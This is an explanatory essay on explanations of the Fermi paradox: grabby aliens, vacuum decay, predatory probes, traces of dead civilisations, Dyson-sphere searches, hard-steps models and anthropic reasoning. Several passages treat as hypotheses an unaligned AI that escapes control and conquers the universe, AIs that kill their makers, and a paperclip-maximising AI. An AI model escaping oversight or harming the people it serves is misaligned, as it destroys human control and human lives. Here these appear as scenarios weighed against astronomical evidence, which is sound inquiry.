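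Aaronson argues that an expanding civilisation could contain trillions of times as many conscious beings as all the planets it has not reached. If we count those beings among the observers we might have been, it is very strange that we find ourselves outside such a civilisation. Hanson told him that the model takes as given that our experience is human. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain when humans appeared, but it leaves out evidence that could count heavily against the model. The problem goes away if the expanding machines are not conscious.

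A reader of Aaronson's post points out that the model does not explain the silence within the Milky Way. Our galaxy is only about 100,000 light years across, while a civilisation might spend ten million years at home before it expands. Neighbours in that early phase would have had plenty of time to send us signals. Under the model, we have no such neighbours because civilisations are very rare. So explaining the silence nearby still requires a large filter, and the selection effect helps explain only the silence of distant galaxies.

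*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that a scenario in which most regions are full and ours happens to be empty is in tension with the cosmological principle, the idea that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. This seems less serious for the grabby aliens model itself, in which about half of the universe is still empty. The paper also lists as an advantage that astronomers could test the scenario by searching distant galaxies.

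*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts most of the model but not the assumption that expansion is visible. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, that expansion causes changes too subtle for us to have noticed. If so, we can't infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, and surveys might find the edges of alien territory as long, faint arcs.

### At the speed of light and beyond

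Vacuum decay is a limiting case because it spreads at almost exactly the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived. Hanson and colleagues mention Adam Brown's suggestion that each grabby civilisation might set off a vacuum decay soon after it begins. Hanson excluded this possibility in 1998 by calculating the filter's size on the condition that the universe had not already undergone such a change.

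Our survival so far is poor evidence about how often such disasters happen, because nobody lives where one has happened. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that the Earth's late formation is better evidence. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would have appeared earlier, before one reached them. Suppose civilisations began to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, at a steady rate, and a decay reached any given place once every billion years on average. Only about one civilisation in 11,000 would appear as late as we did, at 13.8 billion years. If a decay came only once every ten billion years, about 39% would. The argument is weaker if civilisations have become more common over time, as they do under the theory of hard steps.

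Unlike a fast replicator, vacuum decay leaves nothing that could settle other stars, so it could be a true future filter. But selection hides only the civilisations that set off a decay. If 1% of a million civilisations expanded slowly enough for us to see and the rest set off a decay, almost nowhere would survive, but observers in any surviving place should still expect to see about 10,000 expansions. Vacuum decay would therefore have to stop practically every civilisation, as any other future filter would.

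*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers an unaligned AI that could travel faster than light and conquer the whole universe, perhaps quickly. No new civilisation could arise afterwards, so any civilisation that exists should expect to be the first, or nearly the first. It would see an empty sky, and its own AI might be the one that conquers the universe.

This explanation needs only one AI, so it doesn't have to show why every civilisation fails. The post raises several objections. Faster-than-light travel may be impossible, or possible only through wormholes whose ends someone must first tow into place slower than light. The universe may also be too large. Filling one with 10 to the power of 10³⁰ places would take more than 3 × 10³⁰ doublings, which is far too slow even at one doubling a second. And if AI does not usually escape control, the argument gives no reason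 to expect that ours will. A commenter on the post considers rare life a likelier explanation of the silence, and it requires no new physics.

Hanson considered a gentler version in 1998. With faster-than-light travel, the first civilisation anywhere might choose to keep the universe looking natural and force every later civilisation to do the same. If such travel is impossible, this explanation would require nearly all civilisations to share that unusual preference.

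### Probes that hunt young civilisations

Other civilisations could also impose a filter. In 1983 the scientist and novelist David Brin discussed the possibility of predatory probes that search for other life and destroy it. Such probes could stop careful civilisations as well as careless ones, as long as they were easy to find.

A fairly small number of probes could do this in time. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light years near the Sun. If probes waited at one star in a million, the nearest probe would typically be about 350 light years from a new civilisation. It could detect the civilisation's first radio signals and strike at close to the speed of light about 700 years after they were sent, quite possibly before the civilisation had reached another star. If probes waited at one star in a thousand, the attack would typically come after about 70 years. Even at that density,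 there would be about a 13% chance that no probe was near enough to have reached us yet, because we have been sending radio signals for only roughly a century. Our survival is therefore some evidence against a dense network of probes, but hardly any against a sparse one.

Hanson replies that the probes would probably also colonise the systems they visit. If settling a system takes little effort, it gives the hunters more probes and denies resources to their rivals. If they can also hide where they came from, they risk little by settling. We would then see their colonies, or they would have taken over the solar system long ago.

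The reply is convincing for probes that compete with one another, but less so for probes under strict instructions. Makers who feared that the copies would turn on them might forbid their probes to multiply freely. One controlled network could keep a whole galaxy quiet, which is easier to believe than a million civilisations all choosing to stay at home. The difficulty returns on a larger scale, because the silence extends to millions of galaxies. Either one network would have to have reached all of them, or each galaxy would have to have its own network that also stays out of sight.

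Some writers have proposed predator probes that attack only other probes. Kipping cites work by Duncan Forgan, who found that such predators generally do not reduce the number of probes by much. They are therefore not a good explanation for why self-replicating probes have not reached us.

Predatory probes, like an AI that destroys young civilisations across a galaxy, are a filter for their victims but not for their makers. A civilisation might reduce the danger by sending no signals, but this would not help if the probes search for planets with life.

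### Why fast replicators are not a future filter

Selection can hide a few fast expansions, but not easily a large number. Suppose again that a million civilisations have reached our stage within view. If we could always see an expansion, at most about 3 in a million could have launched one. At 99% of light speed, the limit rises to about 1 in 10,000, even if we don't count the fact that none has arrived here as evidence. For nearly all of the million to have launched expansions we can't see, the fronts would have to travel within about one part in a million of the speed of light. At that speed, the dust that worried Armstrong and Sandberg would be even more dangerous.

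If a million civilisations have reached our stage, we need to explain why so few of them expanded, and a future filter is one possible answer. If civilisations are as rare as Hanson and colleagues estimate, no future filter is needed, because few expansions have begun near enough for us to see, and most that would have been visible from a given place have already reached it, leaving no one there to see them.

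The fast replicators are not the filter in either case, because they have already spread among the stars. When observers do not see them, it is because observers survive only in places the replicators have not reached.

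## What each candidate would leave to see, and what searches have found

Whether an empty search counts against a catastrophe depends, as in the earlier example of ruins, on how often its traces appear and how long each one lasts:

expected number visible = r × τ

Here r is the number of new traces per year and τ is the number of years each stays visible. If one civilisation in our galaxy collapses every thousand years and its ruins stay visible for ten years, the expected number of visible ruins is 0.01, so finding none is almost no evidence against the collapses. If the ruins stayed visible for a million years, we would expect about 1,000, and a thorough search that found none would rule the scenario out.

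A trace that spreads is much harder to miss, because a civilisation that has settled a million stars could be noticed at any of them and stays visible for as long as it lasts. The silent sky is therefore much stronger evidence about whether civilisations expand than about whether they go extinct.

No search covers everything. If astronomers would have noticed a fraction f of the traces that exist, the expected number of discoveries is r × τ × f, and the chance of finding none is

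e^(−rτf)

An empty search is strong evidence against a scenario only if rτf is at least about three.

### Dead planets

In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) went through the ways people might destroy their own civilisation and worked out what an astronomer on another planet would see.

A nuclear war would begin with a flash of gamma rays. Stevens and colleagues put the energy of the world's arsenals at about 10¹⁹ joules. The flash would look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst only from within about eight times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The war would have to release at least a billion times as much energy to be detectable from outside the Solar System.

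The fallout is more promising. It could ionise the air and make the green glow of oxygen in the upper atmosphere about ten times as bright for several years. Each kiloton of explosive power would also produce about 5,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, a gas astronomers can look for in ultraviolet light. But dust would hide much of this for about ten years. Because an asteroid impact would also raise dust, astronomers would have to catch several of these signs in quick succession to identify a nuclear war, ideally on a planet they had already observed when its air was clear.

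An engineered disease would leave bodies, and the bacteria that break them down release methane and methanethiol, a sulphur gas that no known lifeless process makes. If the disease killed a population the size of ours, about 100,000 tonnes of methanethiol would enter the air over a year, and the signs would disappear almost as quickly. If it killed every animal on the planet, about a thousand times as much would enter the air over some 30 years. Even then, the methanethiol would probably be too thin to detect, so astronomers would have to look for ethane, which absorbs infrared light and forms when methanethiol breaks down.

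Planet-bound replicators would leave the longest-lasting trace of the three. If they turned a quarter of all living matter into copies of themselves a thousandth of a millimetre across, the planet would have dusty air and dunes of artificial sand. A surface of small grains brightens when the light comes from directly behind the observer, because the grains then hide their own shadows. The Moon brightens by about 40% this way. Astronomers might see a similar brightening just before the planet passed behind its star. Stevens and colleagues estimate that rain and rivers would take several thousand years to carry the sand to the sea floor.

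The sand would therefore far outlast the waste heat. If a million civilisations in our galaxy had ended this way over five billion years and the sand stayed visible for 5,000 years, we would expect one planet to be covered in sand now, compared with 0.0003 planets still warm.

Of the signs that Stevens and colleagues list, only the sand would point clearly to a dead civilisation, because a living one could produce the others. One of these is air polluted with CFCs, industrial gases that damage ozone and last between ten and 100,000 years, depending on the type. If a planet's air contains only the long-lived types, production has stopped, either because the planet's industry has died or because its people learned that CFCs were harmful.

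The table uses the durations from *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* and assumes that each type of trace appears somewhere in the galaxy once every thousand years.

| Cause | Possible trace | How long it lasts | Expected number visible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Glowing air, less ozone, then dust | Up to 5 years | 0.005 or fewer |
| Engineered disease | Ethane and methane | 1 to 30 years | 0.001 to 0.03 |
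| Planet-bound replicators | Dusty air, artificial sand | Over 1,000 years | 1 or more |
| Industrial pollution | CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | 0.01 to 100 |
| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris | Up to 100,000 years | Up to 100 |

These numbers are for the whole galaxy, but telescopes can examine the atmospheres of only nearby rocky planets. Most of the methods rely on transits, when a planet crosses in front of its star and some starlight passes through its atmosphere. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb Space Telescope to do this mainly for planets of small stars within about 33 light years. Webb might detect CFCs there at ten times the Earth's level. They looked to PLATO, a planned planet-hunting telescope, and a new generation of very large ground-based telescopes for more planets and better measurements.

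About 400 of the galaxy's hundred billion stars are within 33 light years, so f is at most about 4 in a billion. Even if the galaxy contained 100 ruined planets, the chance that any was that close would be less than one in a million. If traces last 100,000 years and astronomers examined every nearby planet without finding ruins, this would be strong evidence only against a galaxy in which about 7,500 civilisations collapse every year, far more than the number of stars it forms in a year.

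So searches for dead planets have excluded practically nothing so far, and they will not exclude much for a long time. Nuclear war, disease and planet-bound replicators would all leave nothing we should have seen. The same is true of an AI that killed its makers and then broke down, since the virus or war it used would leave the same traces as any other. This is no evidence that any of these catastrophes happens. Wilman and colleagues point out that a galaxy full of undetectable life would look the same to us as one where life is extremely rare.

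### A civilisation at its loudest

Dying civilisations would be easier to detect if they were extremely bright. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (from the Greek for "last"), Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilisation we detect will probably be an unusually loud one in a brief, unstable and perhaps final phase.

He starts by noting that astronomers have often found unusual cases first. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the dense remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than 1% of all stars are. A galaxy like ours has only about two supernovae a century, but astronomers detect thousands a year because each is visible from so far away.

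Kipping's model compares civilisations in a loud phase with those in a quiet one. A source that is four times as bright is visible from twice as far, so we can see it in eight times the volume. In general, the volume grows as luminosity to the power 3/2, and the ratio of loud civilisations to quiet ones among those we could detect is approximately

N₊/N₋ ≈ η (L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

L₊ and L₋ are the loud and quiet luminosities, and η is the share of all civilisations' time that is loud. If η is one in a million, loud civilisations dominate when they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones.

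A civilisation has only so much energy to spend, which ties its brightness to how long the loud phase lasts. Suppose a fraction f₊ of civilisations have a loud phase that takes up a fraction t₊ of their lifetime and uses a fraction α of their lifetime energy. Loud civilisations then dominate if

α > (t₊/f₊²)^(1/3)

If every civilisation has a loud phase that lasts a millionth of its lifetime, or about four days in 10,000 years, that phase must use more than 1% of all the energy the civilisation ever has. If only one civilisation in a hundred has such a phase, the requirement rises to about 22%. If fewer than one in a thousand do, the requirement exceeds 100%, so it cannot be met.

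Kipping names global nuclear war as the brightest event a civilisation like ours could produce, but it falls far short of his condition. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. At that rate, 1% of the energy used over 10,000 years is 6 × 10²² joules, or about 6,000 times the energy in the world's arsenals. The war could still outshine quiet civilisations in gamma rays, which they hardly emit, but, as shown earlier, its flash would be undetectable from another star. Kipping's model compares loud civilisations with quiet ones and does not cover whether we could detect either.

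The general point about selection still seems right, and it suggests a sensible way to search. Kipping recommends using telescopes that watch the whole sky repeatedly, such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, to look for any brief event that is hard to explain by natural causes. Watching continuously also helps with short traces, because a ten-year survey would catch every sufficiently bright event during that time, however brief. But if the hypothesis is correct, finding a dying civilisation first would not show that most civilisations die that way, just as finding the first exoplanets around a pulsar did not show that most planets orbit pulsars.

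### Heat from whole galaxies

Expansion should leave a lasting trace. However a civilisation uses starlight, the energy eventually has to leave as waste heat, mostly in the infrared. If colonists surrounded most of a galaxy's stars with collectors, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for such galaxies in the maps of WISE, a satellite that surveyed the whole sky in infrared. Its second paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), set out how to convert infrared brightness into limits on a civilisation's energy use. It also argued that civilisations filling whole galaxies might be easier to tell apart from natural objects than collectors around a single star.

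*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reported the main survey a year later. It covered about 100,000 galaxies near enough for WISE to see as more than points. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that the share could be above 50%, and these probably have a natural explanation. One of them, Arp 220, is a pair of merging galaxies full of dust, which absorbs light from newborn stars and gives off heat much as collectors would.

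Finding none in 100,000 galaxies means, at the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 hold a civilisation that takes more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. If each galaxy has as many stars as ours, the chance that any one star gives rise to such a civilisation is below about 3 in 10¹⁶. This is a filter of at least 15.5 powers of ten, and it holds even if no one can travel between galaxies. Without this result, someone who doubts such travel could count only the Milky Way's 11 powers. If a tenth of the 15.5 powers lies ahead of us, our own chance of becoming such a civilisation is about 1 in 35.

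The result is strong evidence against the greediest colonists, such as those Hanson expected competition to produce or a paperclip-making AI. It is weaker evidence against more modest ones, because if a civilisation had settled every star in a galaxy but took only a tenth of the light, its waste heat would be hard to distinguish from the glow of ordinary dust.

Colonists might also build where the survey could not detect them. Osmanov (2025), in *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies*, considers structures so far from a galaxy's centre that their radiation blends into the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. That glow is brightest at a wavelength of about a millimetre, roughly 50 times the longest wavelength WISE observed. Such cold structures would have to be enormous, because a surface at a hundredth of the temperature needs a hundred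 million times the area to give off the same power. It is therefore unlikely that every civilisation would build them, though one with a reason to operate at low temperatures might.

The limit also assumes that the galaxies are independent, which holds only if civilisations stay in their home galaxies. In the grabby aliens model, one civilisation could eventually occupy more than 100,000 galaxies, so the whole survey might lie in a single gap between expanding civilisations. Finding none in the survey would then be weak evidence about the rest of the universe, especially if civilisations expand so fast that their light reaches us only shortly before they do.

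### Seven stars with too much infrared

Civilisations that never leave home could still surround their star with collectors. A complete shell would hide the star, but a partial Dyson sphere would dim it slightly and add infrared light. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) used these effects to limit how common partial spheres could be within about 16,000 light years. The limits were fairly weak except for nearly complete spheres, because dust around young stars looks much like a partial sphere.

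Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, searched for individual cases. They combined WISE's infrared maps with visible-light data from the Gaia satellite and near-infrared data from the 2MASS survey for about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. They compared each star with models of a star partly covered by warm collectors, and discarded those that looked young or had another obvious explanation. Seven stars remained, all red dwarfs.

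If the infrared light came from collectors, they would be using between 7% and 17% of each star's output. Although the stars are small, the collectors around candidate E would use up to about 50 billion times as much energy as humanity does.

Dust from colliding planets or left over from a star's formation fitted poorly, though it had seemed a natural explanation. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third paper of the series, found that all seven stars are ordinary mature red dwarfs. They took spectra of two of the seven and of three similar stars that had narrowly missed the original selection. Four of the five showed no hydrogen emission, and the fifth showed only the weak emission of an active star. Young stars still gathering gas emit much more strongly. The only mature stars known to have very dusty discs are bigger stars and a few red dwarfs that emit in hydrogen.

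A better explanation was that the light came from something behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred over 6 arcseconds at one of the two relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star merges with it in the image. Galaxies with a bright, dust-covered black hole at the centre are hard to see in visible light but shine in the infrared. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources, which red dwarfs rarely produce, close to three of the stars and proposed that galaxies of this kind could explain all seven.

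The same team then observed one of the three, candidate G, with networks of linked radio telescopes. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren et al., 2025) showed that the radio source is the active centre of a galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett et al., 2026) examined the remaining six and the three extra stars. The team checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star or slightly to one side, and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images.

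Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, settled two more cases by observing candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. The images show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, whereas a Dyson sphere at the right temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across and would look like a single point. At 15 micrometres, candidate D's star supplies only about 2% of the light. The spectra confirm that both galaxies are billions of light years away.

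| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed sphere | Share of starlight | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong: a radio source almost on top of the star |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong: a second object 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Webb images and spectrum |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Webb images and spectrum |
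| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Radio images of an active galaxy |

Five of the original seven stars now have a good natural explanation, and A and F remain less certain. Among the three extra stars, H and J show marginal signs of contamination and I shows none. This doesn't make I much more promising, because Ren and colleagues also found no clear sign of contamination for D, where Webb later found a galaxy.

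### Why the galaxies were a surprise

Suazo and colleagues had concluded that background galaxies could affect only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that any given star has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy. They applied this to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments.

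Zackrisson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original search, trace the error to faint stars that may appear in WISE's catalogue at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them adds to their light. The estimate should therefore start from all five million stars, which gives about 60 alignments. This figure is too high, because many of those galaxies would also show up in visible light and the search would have discarded them.

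It is still unclear whether there are enough galaxies of the right kind to explain all seven candidates. That would take at least 0.5 per square degree of sky, or 6 if each had to lie within an arcsecond of its star. Counts of the brightest dust-covered black holes give only 0.032 per square degree. But most of the candidates are fainter than the galaxies in those counts, and fainter galaxies are more common, perhaps by a factor of ten at the relevant brightness. The infrared light from candidate E's galaxy also seems to come mainly from newborn stars, so more than one kind of galaxy can look like a Dyson sphere. Ren and colleagues used a far higher density in 2024, about 117 per square degree. That looks too high, since it would put a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of about 1,500 of the stars.

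Better maps would prevent most of these false alarms, but the telescopes that could make them, such as the proposed PRIMA and GREX-PLUS, would not fly before the 2030s. Until then, Zackrisson and colleagues recommend checking early in a search whether the infrared light is off-centre, though they note that this test missed the galaxy behind candidate D.

### What this means for civilisations that stay at home

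If every candidate turns out to be natural, fewer than about 3 stars in five million have a partial Dyson sphere of the kind the search could detect. The true limit is looser if the search discarded some real spheres along with dust and galaxies. Even the strict limit would allow about 60,000 such spheres in the Milky Way, because the sample contains only one in 20,000 of the galaxy's stars.

Some explanations of the silence need more than sixty thousand civilisations. In the earlier example of permanent lockdowns, about 100,000 locked-down civilisations would exist now, or one for every million stars. If they all had detectable collectors, the search should have found about five, and the chance of finding none would be 0.7%.

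The search sets a tighter limit on AIs that kill their makers and then stay in their home system, because they could run on their star's energy for billions of years. Garrett's optimistic figures imply 50 million civilisations in the galaxy so far. If each had left behind an AI that was still running, there would be one for every 2,000 stars and about 2,500 in the sample. In that case, at most about one in 800 of these AIs could be using enough starlight for the search to detect. This counts against a galaxy full of AIs that stay in their home systems and use as much energy as they can get, but not against AIs that need very little or that switched themselves off.

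A civilisation that uses little energy remains just as hard to find. If humanity's energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, it would reach a tenth of the Sun's output in about 1,100 years. But Wilman and colleagues suggest that long-lived civilisations may settle at a level they can sustain. A stable population, even several times larger than today's, could live well on the output of solar panels covering less than a tenth of the Earth's land. No waste-heat survey could detect such a civilisation from another star.

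## Whether most of the filter is already behind us

If the steps from dead matter to our stage were hard enough, the sky would be empty even if every civilisation that got this far went on to settle the stars. This explanation only requires the origin of life, or some later step, to be extremely improbable. It doesn't require a disaster that stops a million different civilisations, or a government that lasts half a billion years. Nobody knows how probable any of the steps was.

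### Steps too slow for one planet

The physicist Brandon Carter gave the best-known argument for very hard past steps in 1983, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. Carter saw no reason for that lifetime to be related to the average time evolution would need to produce observers like us, since one depends on nuclear physics and the other on biology. If evolution usually took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. If it took about the same time, that would be a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, observers never evolve on nearly every planet, and on the few where they do, they tend to appear late. Carter chose this last option and concluded that observers are very rare.

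He put the delay down to a few hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet has. If step i takes τᵢ years on average, and the planet stays habitable for a much shorter time T, the chance of completing n such steps in order is about

(T/τ₁) × (T/τ₂) × … × (T/τₙ) ÷ n!

A hard step is about as likely to happen in one million years as in any other. On the few planets that complete all n hard steps, the steps therefore occur at random times in the habitable period and, on average, divide it into n + 1 equal parts. A harder step reduces the number of planets that succeed, but doesn't change the average timing on those that do. This is why the 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock in Hanson's example took equally long, on average, in the rare hours when someone opened all five.

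Our arrival at the halfway point therefore suggests a single step, and Carter allowed one or two. Climate models have since reduced the estimate of the Earth's habitable future to one to two billion years, which is partly why later estimates of the number of steps, including those behind the grabby aliens model, are higher.

Because the timing of evolutionary steps is such weak evidence of their difficulty, the fossil record sets no upper limit on the past filter. The table shows how long each step would have to take, on average, for biology alone to account for all 22 of Hanson's powers of ten. It assumes 5.4 billion habitable years and equally hard steps.

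| Number of hard steps | Average time each step would need |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10³¹ years |
| 3 | 6 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 6 | 8 trillion years |
| 9 | 360 billion years |
| 12 | 70 billion years |

Hanson guessed in 1998 that nine steps averaging thirty billion years each could supply 18 powers. The formula above gives only about 12, so his steps would have to be harder than he thought. Even so, 70 billion years is only about five times the age of the universe, which doesn't seem excessive for something as complicated as the first cell or the first nucleus.

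There may also be more hard steps than the timing suggests. Hanson's blog posts, collected in *Our Past* on Arjun Panickssery's site, describe a 2022 model by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall in which catastrophes can undo a step. In this model, planets get through the fragile steps mainly when those steps happen in quick succession, before a catastrophe can undo them. Several hard steps could therefore have occurred in a short stretch of Earth's history.

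Snyder-Beattie, Bonsall, Sandberg and Drexler had earlier concluded from the timing of these transitions that intelligent life would usually take longer to appear than the Earth will last, perhaps by many powers of ten. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver objected that we have little reason to expect the same transitions on other planets. Human-like intelligence appeared in one species about 100,000 years ago, and he compares looking for it elsewhere to looking for a particular sound change in the history of English. Hanson replied that "our level" need only mean mastering technologies such as nuclear power and spaceflight, whatever the species looks like. Lineweaver's objection undermines the calculation, but if he is right, the past filter is even larger, because most planets with life never begin the series of transitions that led to us.

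Slow evolution may not explain the silence without extinctions. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) compares many scenarios for how quickly life reaches a space age and how often it dies out on the way. Only scenarios in which life takes at least about a billion years on average explain the silence, and not all of those do. Explaining it also requires at least a moderate chance of extinction at one or more of life's transitions. Those extinctions could all come before our stage, so the result is compatible with a filter entirely behind us.

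### Whether the steps were hard at all

In a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues offer an alternative in which there are no hard steps. They begin with five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which is about what Carter's model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that a step is improbable.

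Mills and colleagues argue that an easy evolutionary step can look unique if the other lineages that took it died out without leaving fossils. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had independently acquired similar ones. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae are known today. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

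The first lineage to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from following, either by occupying all the available space or by destroying the conditions that allowed the step. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to begin, and living things later added oxygen to it. So the fact that life does not keep starting on Earth today is weak evidence about how hard it was to start.

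The reassessment attributes humans' late arrival to oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only roughly the last 400 million years, about 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. On this account, we came late because the Earth became fit for us late, and Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed a quick evolutionary process.

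This is a serious reply to Carter's argument from timing, but it doesn't show that the steps were easy. Both models fit the one history we have, and the reassessment doesn't claim to refute the older one. It also allows that the difficulty may lie in the planet, since oxygen might build up too late or never on a world with different rocks or a different mass. A planet's starting conditions would then be a try-once step, and could be a large part of the past filter.

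The reassessment also describes the Great Filter as depending on the hard-steps model, which seems mistaken. Hanson inferred the filter from the empty sky and used hard steps only to suggest where it might be. The silence would still need an explanation if every past step turned out to be easy.

### Averages that hide an empty galaxy

We can believe that other civilisations are numerous on average and still have good reason to expect none. Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argue this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They criticise the usual way of using the Drake equation, which is to multiply together a single best guess for each term. This often gives a large number of civilisations, which makes the silence look paradoxical.

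"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. If that were the true chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when the factors are drawn at random in repeated simulations, to reflect that their true values are unknown, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

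The average is misleading because a few very crowded galaxies pull it up. In half the draws, the expected number of civilisations is below about nine. A few small factors are enough to make the product tiny, even if each best guess was reasonable.

The three researchers replaced each guess in the Drake equation with a range meant to reflect what scientists know. Most of the ranges span a few powers of ten, but the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of about 50 powers of ten, partly because nobody knows how many chemical accidents the first living thing required. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raised the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. These ranges are wide because the result depends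 on how easily we would have noticed another civilisation. A failed search of a few thousand stars raises the chance that we are alone only slightly, but the absence of any civilisation that has spread across the galaxy raises it a lot.

The weak point is the assumed spread of 50 powers of ten. By a rough calculation, keeping the same central estimate but narrowing the spread to 10 powers would cut the chance that the observable universe is otherwise empty from 38% to about 9%. A critic can reasonably say that the conclusion comes mostly from how much uncertainty the researchers assigned to one number. The researchers also treat the terms as independent, although a planet that suits the origin of life may suit later steps too.

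These criticisms affect the percentages more than the main point. Restoring the paradox would require knowing that life begins easily, and nobody knows that. Even a 9% chance of an empty universe is far too high for the silence to be shocking.

A related argument holds that life begins either on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any. Kipping and Lewis make it in a paper described in Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024), using a thought experiment from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If a chemist tries to dissolve an unknown compound in many beakers of water, it will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any. It would dissolve in half only if the slight differences between beakers were just enough to change the result. If the same is true of life, the silence means either that life almost never begins or that it is common and something later stops it.

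Hanson doubts that the origin of life could be the whole filter. In *At Least Two Filters*, a post on Arjun Panickssery's site, he points out that microbes might travel between stars inside dust and rock (panspermia). Clouds of gas could pick up life from the stars they pass and seed the thousands of new stars that form inside them. A single origin could then supply a whole galaxy with living planets, and some later step would have to stop them all. If there was only one great obstacle, he thinks it must have been the development of multicellular life, because everything before that could spread in this way. This is a good argument if microbes can survive the trip. If they can't, a very rare origin of life is enough to explain the silence.

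### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an early and a late filter do not explain our own existence equally well, although the case so far treats them as if they do. In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Grace argued that this assumption makes a late filter much more probable.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with 1,000 planets. In the first, one planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation survives and spreads. In the second, all 1,000 planets reach our stage and one civilisation survives and spreads. The total filter is the same size in both worlds, and the sky is equally empty before anyone has spread. SIA weights each world by the number of civilisations at our stage, so if the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, the second is now 1,000 times as likely as the first. Our chance of surviving falls from about 50% to about 0.2%.

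A thought experiment in *Future Filters [draft]*, a forum post about Grace's argument, shows why someone might reason this way. A factory makes 1,000 clones each morning, and half the time a fault kills 900 of them within the hour. You are one of the clones, and you are still alive after an hour. Since all 1,000 survive on a good day and only 100 on a bad one, the chance that a fault occurred today is 1 in 11. A world with ten times as many survivors becomes ten times as likely, as SIA requires. The comparison is imperfect because the clones all existed before the fault. Opponents of SIA dispute whether we should think of ourselves as possible people who might never have existed.

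The main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Its answer here depends on which observers we count. If we count only those at our stage, the odds stay even, because every observer counted in either world is at our stage. If we also count the survivors' descendants, the answer depends on how typical it would be to live before the expansion. The table assumes that each civilisation at our stage has the same population.

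| Population of the surviving civilisation after it expands | Share of observers at our stage, early filter | Share at our stage, late filter | Odds for the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | All | All | 1 to 1 |
| Same as at our stage | 1 in 2 | 1,000 in 1,001 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,000 times as large | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 2 | 500 to 1 |
| A million times as large | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,001 | 999 to 1 |

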